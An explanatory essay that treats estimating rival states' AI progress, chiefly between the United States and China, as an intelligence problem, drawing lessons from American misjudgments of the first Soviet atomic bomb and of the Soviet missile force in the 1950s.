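# Estimating rival states' AI progress as an intelligence problem

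## What makes estimating a rival's AI an intelligence problem?

Estimating a rival state's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means judging, from partial evidence, which AI systems another country has, how capable they are and how soon it will have better ones. This matters most between the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. These models write software, look for security flaws in other people's software and help with scientific research, all of which armed forces want. Neither country shows the other everything it has, so officials in Washington and Beijing gather what evidence they can and infer the rest, roughly as intelligence services did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

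Much of the worry about dangerous AI doesn't involve an enemy. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text and other data rather than programming its abilities one by one. They find out what it can do by testing it afterwards, so an ability that nobody thinks to test for goes unnoticed. In 2022 researchers found that large language models scored far better on arithmetic problems when asked to write out their reasoning before answering, an ability the models had before anyone knew how to draw it out.

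Competition between states adds a different difficulty, because somebody does know part of the answer and has reasons to hide it. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has measured how well its newest unreleased model breaks into computer networks, and keeps the result secret from American analysts. (The same holds with the countries swapped.) This is a hidden capability, whereas an unrecognized capability is one that nobody has noticed. Espionage can uncover a hidden capability, but even perfect espionage recovers only what the rival's own testers have noticed. Uncovering an unrecognized capability requires testing the model, and therefore access to it. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, a foreign government may well learn things about it that its makers missed.

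Governments also want to know some things that are in no file because they haven't happened yet. Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* separates puzzles, which have an answer even if nobody can find it, from mysteries, whose answer depends on how numerous factors will interact in the future. A paper on the CIA's website (2011) counts the date of the Soviet collapse as a mystery, since the Soviet Union might have lasted well past 1991 if Mikhail Gorbachev had acted differently. The number of advanced chips in a particular Chinese data center tonight is a puzzle. Whether China will match a given American model by next summer is mostly a mystery, because it depends on choices that Chinese executives have yet to make and on what American officials do with export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Better spying helps a great deal with counting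 the chips but much less with predicting whether China will match the model.

### What an estimate has to cover

An analyst who wants a full picture of a rival's AI needs to know about its chips, methods and people, its released and unreleased models, and any systems the state itself runs. The rival protects some of these much more closely than others. The table gives the usual situation, though every row has exceptions.

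| | Usually public | Usually a commercial secret | Possibly a state secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Product specifications, trade figures, sites of large data centers | How many chips a developer has, and how many it uses for training | Purchases that evade export controls; chips set aside for the military |
| Methods | Research papers, patents, published code | The full training recipe and the training data | Techniques from classified work |
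| People | Authors of papers, founders, many job moves | Team sizes, and who works on what | Staff on military or intelligence projects |
| Released models | Behavior, which any user can test; for open-weight models, the parameters too | What the model cost to train | Versions adapted for government use |
| Unreleased models | Hints in announcements and interviews | Test scores, and often the model's existence | Results that a government wants kept quiet |
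| State programs | Policy documents, some budgets and tenders | What contractors supply | Purpose and scale; in a covert program, existence itself |

A company guards its training recipe from competitors, many of them in the same city, and would guard it just as closely if no foreign intelligence service existed. It also wants to impress customers and investors, so it tends to show off results while hiding how it got them. A ministry running a military project may prefer to hide both.

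The United States and China also have access to different information about each other's AI. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which American analysts can download and examine. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, so Chinese analysts can query the models but cannot inspect their weights. Chinese analysts have the advantage in tracking spending, because listed American companies must report their capital spending to shareholders. Both sides have almost no information about the unreleased lead, meaning how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of its best released one.

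Analysts can estimate a rival's progress from its inputs or its outputs. For an input-based estimate, they count the chips a company could have bought, then work out how large a model it could have trained. For an output-based estimate, they download the rival's newest model and give it the same tests as an American one. They can't test unreleased models or secret programs, so for those they rely on inputs and whatever leaks.

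A test of a released model shows the minimum the developer could do when it finished that model, and the developer may have advanced since. An input-based estimate needs a theory of how much capability a given amount of compute (the processing power used to train and run models) produces, and counting chips doesn't provide one. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book written for CIA analysts, argues that the accuracy of a judgment depends on the analyst's mental model and the values of its few key variables, and that further detail makes analysts more confident but barely more accurate. If that is right, combining a very careful count of Chinese chips with a wrong theory of what chips can do would produce a wrong estimate and make analysts more confident in it.

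### Strategic surprise

Governments fear that a bad estimate will lead to strategic surprise. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) define strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. They derive this definition from historical cases and use several criteria to decide whether a surprise was strategic.

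Whether a development counts as a strategic surprise depends partly on who causes it. A rival state acquiring a capability that shifts power can count even if the United States had it first. The person surprised must be a decision maker responsible for policy in the area, so a development that every specialist already knew about can still count. The disruption must be deep and widespread in at least one domain, and it must call for a large response or a shift in policy.

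Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that this last criterion makes the label partly discretionary. A government can turn a modest event into a strategic surprise by panicking over it. A minister who doesn't read a correct estimate will also be as surprised as if it had been wrong. Whether policymakers were surprised is therefore a separate question from whether analysts were wrong.

The definition doesn't require concealment. Soviet officials had said publicly that they meant to launch a satellite, but Sputnik still shocked Americans in 1957 because, as Langan Riekhof and Lin put it, a seemingly backward country had done it first. They also count the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, as a surprise, although Chinese papers and patents had shown the progress behind it.

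Langan Riekhof and Lin consider deception the easiest way to achieve surprise. Russia, for example, made its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 look like training exercises. The other causes they give don't depend on deception by the rival. Sometimes people see the signs and dismiss them. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected the Communist buildup in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Leaders may also be busy with something else, which is how Langan Riekhof and Lin explain the neglect of many warnings about a pandemic before COVID-19. Or the evidence may be split between agencies. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign intelligence agencies and domestic police from combining what they knew.

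Dismissing warning signs is the best-supported recurring pattern. Heuer describes a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five failures to foresee a surprise attack, which compared each government's assumptions about its enemy with the specific reports it received. In 1973, for instance, Israelis believed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power. In all five cases, when reports contradicted the assumption, the government kept the assumption without re-examining it. These cases show how a government can have the evidence and still be surprised, but because Ben-Zvi studied only failures, they don't show how often governments were right to trust a sound assumption over a misleading report.

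### Denial, deception and mirror-imaging

Intelligence services speak of "denial and deception" as one subject, but the two work differently. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, defines denial as activity meant to impair an opponent's collection of intelligence, and deception as feeding information into the opponent's channels to shape its judgments. That information may be false, misleading, or "even true but tailored". A laboratory practices denial if it forbids its staff to publish test scores so that foreign governments cannot see them. It practices deception if it publishes an accurate score for its second-best model to make its progress look slower than it is.

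Bruce's clearest case is a Libyan chemical weapons plant at Rabta. In 1990 Libya staged a fire there to make the plant look inoperable. It painted burn marks on the walls, burned tires for smoke and sent ambulances to the scene. American intelligence at first reported the fire as real. An analyst who had just taken a CIA course on deception then worked out that the plant was intact and still producing.

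Suspecting deception everywhere does harm too. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, worked from what Bruce calls an exaggerated image of all-pervasive Soviet deception, and the damage left many CIA officers hostile to the whole subject for years. In 1984, about 75 officials and experts met to debate whether the Soviet Union had ever deceived the United States at the strategic level, and they could not settle the question. Bruce's impatience with the doubters should be discounted somewhat, because he served in the units that studied deception and wants them restored, and because the doubters could cite Angleton's example.

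AI adds a complication because commercial secrecy and state concealment look the same from outside. When a Chinese company stops publishing its methods, it may be obeying its government or protecting its work from competitors.

Analysts fill gaps like this with assumptions, and the easiest is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will act, or develop a technology, as one's own side did. Heuer gives an example from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts tended to dismiss it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful, which was an American view of South African interests. In 1998, experts similarly assumed that fear of American economic sanctions would keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but India tested them. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging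 may be the best option for an analyst who cannot find out how the other side thinks, but he warns against putting much confidence in the result.

Analysts can also mirror-image a technology by assuming it will develop abroad as it did at home. An analyst who has watched American companies improve their models mainly by buying more chips may conclude that a country short of chips must fall behind. That could be true, but it rests on American experience, and engineers who cannot get the chips have a strong reason to look for other ways to improve their models.

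### Too high, too low, too late

Intelligence agencies can overestimate a rival as well as underestimate it. In 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, which is a formal joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies that records their dissents, held that Iraq had continued its programs for weapons of mass destruction. American forces invaded and found no such program. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the agencies had in mind that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, had practiced denial and deception before, and had repeatedly obstructed United Nations inspectors. His obstruction looked like an attempt to hide something. A rival's secrecy can therefore lead analysts to overestimate its capabilities.

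An estimate can also be wrong about a quantity or a date. In the missile gap of the late 1950s, American estimates of the number of Soviet long-range missiles were far too high. Estimates made before the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, put the date too late and so underrated the Soviet program. Claims about AI can be of either kind. A claim about how many advanced chips China has is about a quantity. A claim about how many months China is behind is about a date, because the lag is the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A wrong date leads governments to mistime their own work. Planners who expect a rival's breakthrough in four years will put off precautions that they would start this month if they expected it in one year.

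## Why did American intelligence misjudge the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The test, which American intelligence named "Joe-1", ended the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Many of the papers behind the estimate are now public, and they show how analysts arrived at 1953 and what evidence they had for an earlier date.

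### The estimates, 1946 to 1949

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and it combined reporting from all the American intelligence services into national estimates. Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) traces these estimates in order. The first was one paragraph in a wider estimate of Soviet weapons, dated 31 October 1946. Its drafters expected a Soviet bomb "at some time between 1950 and 1953" and warned that any such forecast was at best educated guesswork. In December 1947 analysts thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and declined to name a probable date, though by July 1948 they were willing to do so.

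| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date | How late the most probable date was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months to 4 years 4 months |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None, but "doubtful" before 1953 | At least 3 years 4 months |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets had only one way of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |
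| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months |

Steury concludes that the projections became more precise and less accurate. The 1946 estimate gave a wide range of dates, but the range began only four months after the actual test. Over the next two years, analysts learned much more about the Soviet program and used that information to settle on a date near the late end of the range.

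Later writers disagree about the size of the error. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts it at nearly three years, and History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) puts it at one to four years. In the documents, the earliest date estimated for a Soviet bomb was about ten months after the actual test, and the most probable date was nearly four years after it.

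According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified papers, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error in the estimated date was "a few months" and that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise. The committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, then read out the estimate of mid-1953. Hillenkoetter's defense was weak, because he had told President Harry Truman in July 1948 that a test by mid-1950 was only "remotely possible".

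Many people outside the CIA made worse estimates. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime American bomb project, thought the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Truman thought they would never build a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take them six years, two more than it did. Scientists who had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war thought them as able as their American colleagues.

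### Uranium and the American timetable

ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, and many had tracked foreign atomic research for the Manhattan Project. They expected to follow Soviet progress through published papers, with some help from spies. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy in print when the war began, and by March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. So the analysts had to base their estimate on the inputs a bomb program needs, above all uranium.

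Uranium supply seemed a sound basis for estimating the date, because geologists had surveyed Soviet territory before the war and found no rich ore. The United States had access to ore that was at least 50 percent uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, took control of uranium sources abroad to keep the Soviets from getting them. From April 1946, export controls also covered equipment that a uranium plant might need, such as vacuum pumps.

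The analysts used the American timetable to turn the Soviet uranium shortage into a date. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had made only enough uranium metal for a very small test reactor, like the one American physicists first ran in December 1942. As a worst case, they assumed that the Soviets would go on from there at the American pace. The Manhattan Project had taken 31 months to get from its test reactor to its first explosion, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit".

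The later figure of mid-1950 rested on similar reasoning. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that the crucial assumption was a general feeling that the first Soviet test reactor had started up in mid- to late 1947. It actually started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. Adding 31 months to that date gives July 1949, one month before the actual test.

On this arithmetic, American experience offered a rather good timeline for the Soviet program, but the analysts counted from too late a date. Steury concludes instead that it did not offer a valid one. Some of the fit must be luck, since stolen plans sped the Soviets up and a war-damaged economy slowed them down. Still, the late starting date explains the whole error in the analysts' earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb.

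Steury thinks the other three years of the error, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, probably came from the belief that commercial isolation would hold the Soviets back. In March 1948, for example, analysts judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Lowenhaupt, whose section had helped to get vacuum pumps onto the control list, was later unsure whether the controls had slowed the program at all, though he was sure they had made Soviet-bloc factories learn to produce more of the equipment themselves.

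The shortage of ore was also a poor guide to the date of the first bomb. In 1949 the analysts assumed that a ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium after its time in a reactor. A bomb of the kind the Soviets tested needed about six kilograms, which would take 15 to 30 tons of uranium. The reactor itself had to hold more than that, roughly 100 tons for the American type the analysts had in mind. Yet in June 1947 they had already credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide. A shortage on that scale would limit how many bombs the Soviets could build, but it could hardly delay the first one by three years. An analyst who uses a count of chips to estimate the date of a rival's next AI model can make the same mistake.

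### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, came forward in Berlin to report that his old plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January 1947 Lowenhaupt and his colleagues had confirmed the story and learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, purified by distillation.

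Calcium can extract uranium metal from a uranium compound, and the metal can fuel a reactor that makes plutonium. The wartime German atomic project had used calcium this way, but American plants used magnesium because it was cheaper. Purity matters because traces of some elements, especially boron, absorb neutrons and stop the nuclear reaction.

The analysts ruled out other uses for the calcium. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for radio tubes, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American firms made three to five tons a year for purposes outside the atomic program. No ordinary industry needed 30 tons a month of distilled calcium. The British did their own survey in case the evidence was misleading, and reached the same conclusion.

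In 1947 a source inside the Bitterfeld plant brought out shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July for Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles east of Moscow. Western intelligence already suspected Elektrostal because of a report from Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who had interviewed for a job there, turned it down and fled to the West. He said a team of German specialists was processing uranium there on a production scale. Late in the year an American laboratory found that samples of the distilled calcium met American atomic standards. Lowenhaupt writes that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of Bitterfeld as the Russians did. They prepared to sabotage the shipments with neutron-absorbing boron, but their agent at the plant refused for fear of being caught.

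Steury writes that the calcium pointed to as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Lowenhaupt gets 50 to 60 tons from the designs that German engineers at Bitterfeld drew up for plants in the Soviet Union, so the figure is better read as planned capacity than as metal the Soviets already had. Either way, it conflicted with analysts' estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, 2,200 tons, which would have lasted about three years at 60 tons a month.

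In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors, but noted that the known ore could not support a project of that size. The Soviets might have been planning beyond their means, or the estimate of their ore might have been too low. The analysts accepted the first explanation and added that the program did not seem to be going well. Lowenhaupt says that nobody considered the second, and he calls this hubris.

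The analysts used the calcium evidence but gave more weight to the ore figures, so Burr's account, in which the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates failed to consider the calcium, is too simple. By mid-1949 the Soviets had stockpiled 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. From the ore, analysts thought 850 tons probable and 1,320 tons possible. They favored the ore estimate by assuming a single reactor and treating any others as covered by the stated margin of error.

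The analysts' confidence in the surveys seems a likelier cause than distrust of covert sources, which Steury suggests scientists used to hard data may have felt. Such distrust doesn't fit the calcium evidence very well, because that evidence came with laboratory analyses and box-by-box shipping records, and the analysts had pursued it eagerly for two years. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained of an "almost total failure" by conventional intelligence, by which he meant ore estimates based entirely on prewar geology.

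American analysts underestimated the Soviet supply of usable uranium. By 1946 the Soviets were mining uranium in the Urals that was poorer than North American ore but good enough. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that new evidence put Soviet reserves higher than it had supposed, yet six months later it reported that the information did not allow a reappraisal. In the report of 24 August 1949, analysts admitted that the Soviets were finding ways to use low-grade ore, but could not estimate on what scale.

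Even if analysts had fully trusted the calcium evidence, they would have learned more from it about the size of the program than about its date. The best clue to the date was a change in the purity the Soviets required of the calcium they ordered. Their requirements were theoretical in November 1946 and much more realistic in February 1947. Lowenhaupt later understood that the test reactor had started up between those two dates. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed the change to experiments on a small mock-up of a reactor, which is why their dating was six months late.

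Mirror-imaging also led the analysts to misjudge which kind of reactor to expect. Every reactor of this type needs either graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. The purity of the calcium pointed to graphite, because a heavy-water reactor would have tolerated less pure metal. But the Americans had used very pure uranium in their own heavy-water reactor and assumed that the Soviets might do the same, so they left both possibilities open in the 1949 estimate. According to the Wilson Center, the CIA knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but did not know that Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

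### Secrecy, deception and espionage

The Soviet security services made direct evidence very hard to get. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes ten closed nuclear cities that appeared on no map, four of them begun in 1946 and 1947. Staff referred to uranium by code names such as lead, tar and phosphorus. In November 1945 Kurchatov asked to move the first plutonium plant to a lakeside site because steam from cooling towers at the original site might have revealed it. The Soviets kept the German scientists, who were the West's best source, away from work directly on the bomb. Through them, Western intelligence learned mostly about uranium metal and who was making it.

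All of this was very thorough denial. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet spymaster, suggested in his memoir *Special Tasks* that the Soviets also practiced deception, and that a deception program lay behind the American belief in a Soviet uranium shortage. Steury rejects this. He argues that the analysts got their confidence from geological surveys made before the war, when no one had reason to doctor them, and the documents fit his explanation well. Sudoplatov is also a poor witness. His memoir came out in 1994, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Pavel A. Sudoplatov*, more than forty years after the events, and historians have found many errors in what he wrote about atomic spying.

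Espionage against the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr. They could also read the official American history of the project, published in 1945. And they knew that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known until July 1945. Steury calls that advantage incalculable. ORE's analysts made little allowance for any of this because they thought a lack of good uranium ore would cancel out whatever the Soviets gained from spies or German scientists. At the end of January 1950, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, confessed to passing its secrets to Moscow, but in July CIA analysts still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the project.

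ORE also gave Soviet atomic energy little attention, devoting none of its about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 to the subject. Its analysts wrote regular memoranda and status reports on it, but their superiors were busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian election and the question of whether Moscow meant to start a war. Steury thinks they were right to say that it probably did not. A committee that investigated ORE in early 1949, months before the test, criticized a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence.

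Historians still disagree about how much the organization of atomic intelligence mattered. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, two reviewers dispute the historian Vince Houghton's claim that centralized control of atomic intelligence leads to better estimates. They blame wrong assumptions, which went unchallenged because government had shut out many of its wartime scientists. British evidence partly supports them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee also relied mainly on the supposed shortage of uranium, and its forecast of a Soviet bomb by January 1951 was late by well over a year. But the two countries shared much of their information, so the British error is not fully independent.

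### How American aircraft found the test

The Soviet government said nothing about its test, and the United States learned of it only because a few officials had prepared to detect one while most analysts thought it was years away. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere. *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, in Invention & Technology, quotes him as writing that this might be the only way to discover that another country had tested a weapon. By the spring of 1949 the Air Force was making routine flights as part of an interim monitoring network.

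On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried filter paper at 18,000 feet. Technicians measured 85 radioactive counts a minute on the paper, 35 above the threshold for an alert, according to Northrup and Rock's account in a CIA journal. It was the network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. The Air Force sent up more planes. Tracerlab, a private contractor, and the Los Alamos laboratory each analyzed the debris and found the products of recent nuclear fission. The Navy found more in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington, and British aircraft picked up traces north of Scotland. Meteorologists traced the winds back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. Scientists could also tell from the debris that it had been a plutonium bomb.

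On 9 September Hillenkoetter reported abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific to Truman, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis. By 20 September the government's senior scientific advisers had endorsed that conclusion. On the same day ORE issued a paper repeating mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Burr takes this as a sign of how out of touch with scientific intelligence ORE's analysts had become. But very few people knew about the detection network, so the analysts may simply not have been told.

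When Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, he assured Americans that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949). Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could detect a test, and they had kept quiet to avoid giving Washington a reason to speed up its weapons work. After the announcement, they tried to create the false impression that they had possessed the bomb since 1947, which made their program look further ahead than it was. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, thinks the test might have remained secret if the American detection network had not been ready in time.

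### What Washington did next

In October 1949, a few weeks after the announcement of the Soviet test, Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. In about a month, the error had changed from underestimating the Soviet program to overestimating it.

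The missed date also became an argument in the debate over the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed building it. Its supporters replied that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected and might well be ahead on the hydrogen bomb too. Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950, when the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen program. Russian sources published after the Cold War, which Holloway describes, show that the Soviets were not ahead. They had about as many useful ideas as the Americans in 1950, but they kept working on an unworkable early design until early 1954. They did test a hydrogen bomb of a different, original design in August 1953, nine months after the first American one, and the timing again surprised Washington.

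In April 1950 officials completed NSC 68, a report to the president that called for a massive increase in military spending, partly to offset the Soviet bomb. Soviet leaders had kept quiet about the bomb in the hope of avoiding such a buildup. The bomb also emboldened Joseph Stalin, who went on to approve North Korea's plan to invade the South. ORE failed to foresee that invasion as well, and the CIA dissolved the office at the end of 1950.

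## Why did American intelligence see far too many Soviet missiles?

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October and November it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2. Over the next three years American agencies forecast that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of ICBMs, but in mid-1961 the Soviets had only four launchers. Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

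### The numbers, 1957 to 1961

The largest forecast came a few weeks after Sputnik 2. By then the agencies had detected four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of them satellite launches. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they estimated that the Soviets would have their first ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 "two or at most three years" after the first ten. That puts the 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962, the same dates as in a CIA briefing note, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, gave mid-1960 to mid-1961 in his 1968 review of the episode, included in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). His range leaves out the three-year case.

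The drafters had chosen the number 500 arbitrarily, to see whether the Soviet economy could bear a program of that size. They assumed a peak output of 40 missiles a month, estimated that putting the missiles on trains or in fixed sites would cost 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars, and judged the whole program well within Soviet means. Deep in the discussion, they also wrote that they had no evidence the Soviets were planning it. But in the conclusions, which also circulated separately, they defined a "substantial" force as 500 missiles and said they expected the Soviets to seek one as fast as possible.

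The 1957 figure of 500 counts missiles, but later estimates mostly count launchers, and a launcher can have more than one missile. The 1957 drafters assumed 50 sites with five launchers each, or 250 launchers. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, with 175 to 270 missiles (the text is in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*). Summaries often compare the 500 missiles with the 140 to 200 launchers, which makes the first correction look larger than it was.

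The table gives launchers throughout. It leaves out dissents, except in August 1960, when the agencies could not agree on one forecast.

| Date of estimate | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | About 250, reached at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No forecast |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 50–200, depending on the agency | 200–700, depending on the agency |
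| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (strength in September) | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

The later count comes from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter based on analysis of the whole Soviet program in the 1960s. Even the figure of 10 to 25 was somewhat high. The agencies' forecast for mid-1963, made in the same month, was very accurate.

### Known performance, unknown deployment

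Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, explained the difficulty in an unpublished briefing note he drafted in February 1961. American stations monitored Soviet test flights, and spy planes had photographed the test range. Kent thought analysts could use this evidence to work out the missile's range, propulsion, accuracy and warhead within tolerable margins, and outside scientists had checked the results. But he called the evidence on how many missiles the Soviets were building and where they were putting them "fragmentary and equivocal".

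Kent wrote that he would have preferred to give no numbers. For a less important weapon, the agencies could have waited for better evidence. But the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer, so he felt they had to give figures. Stoertz adds that American defense planners were pressing for numbers.

So the analysts had to estimate the force indirectly. For the estimate of February 1960, they calculated that Soviet planners would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in mid-1961. The Soviets could reach that number only with a crash program, and the analysts saw no sign of one, so they assumed a smaller force that would still deter the United States and could strike first if war seemed certain. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the resulting range was the output of one assembly plant and the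 high end the output of two. No one had established how many missiles any Soviet plant was producing.

Analysts based these figures on what Americans thought the Soviets ought to want. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the analysts conceded by August 1960 that the targeting calculation gave results too varied to be a reliable basis for an estimate. They kept using general arguments about Soviet strategy and the pace of the program.

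Hard evidence about Soviet missile tests did lower the estimates. A panel of missile experts that advised the CIA had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When the panel met again in August 1959, it learned of only 15. It dropped the idea that the Soviets were running a crash program and called their pace "deliberate". The panel still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962, because it did not doubt that the Soviets would deploy a missile they kept testing.

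### Looking for launch sites

By April 1960 a working group from several agencies had examined about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range. Of the others, it rated none probable, four possible and twelve undetermined, and it doubted or rejected the rest.

Stoertz reports that the estimators concluded that a lack of firm evidence of missile deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. A failed search is evidence against a missile force only to the extent that the search would have found one, and this search was limited. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Dwight Eisenhower had stopped the flights for sixteen months during the controversy. Soviet security also hid nearly all the factories involved.

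This reasoning worked for individual launch sites but much less well for the program as a whole. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's research on Soviet missile production and deployment, asked American contractors what it took to put missiles into service. Inlow estimated that a Soviet force of 500 on the forecast schedule would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Parkinson and Potter write that the patchy U-2 coverage could explain the missing launch sites but not the lack of any trace of all this activity.

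In a dissenting footnote in August 1960, the Army's intelligence chief wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, but he didn't take his argument far enough, and the Army and Navy still expected about 200 launchers by mid-1963, more than twice the actual number. In briefing notes of May 1961, the CIA cut its estimate for mid-1961 from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100. It noted that a "rigid interpretation of the evidence" could give fewer than 50, but it did not adopt that interpretation.

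### The decision the analysts missed

In September 1961 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and to develop a better one. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sets out this conclusion, which remains an American inference from photographs and test data. The missile's drawbacks are consistent with it. The SS-6, as Americans called it, weighed about 500,000 pounds, its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed an enormous amount of support equipment. Its replacement, the SS-7, was smaller and used fuel that crews could store.

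The SS-6 was a reliable rocket, and the Soviets used it to launch satellites and kept testing it. American analysts saw the continued tests as the strongest evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely. They were right about the missile's performance, but that was not enough to show what the Soviets planned, and the Soviet command chose not to buy many.

Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, told the White House in early September 1961 that the Soviets had kept their missile force small although they could have deployed many more missiles (Cabell (1961), in *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces*). If he was right, the forecasts had mainly overestimated how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted, rather than how many Soviet industry could build. Officials had already argued in public over this difference. In 1959 Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy testified that the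 Soviets "could have" three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. But the agencies had even less evidence of Soviet intentions than of Soviet production.

### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". This deception was the opposite of the staged fire at the Libyan chemical plant, because he was trying to make a weak program look strong. It depended on denial, since the secrecy around Soviet factories kept anyone from checking his claim.

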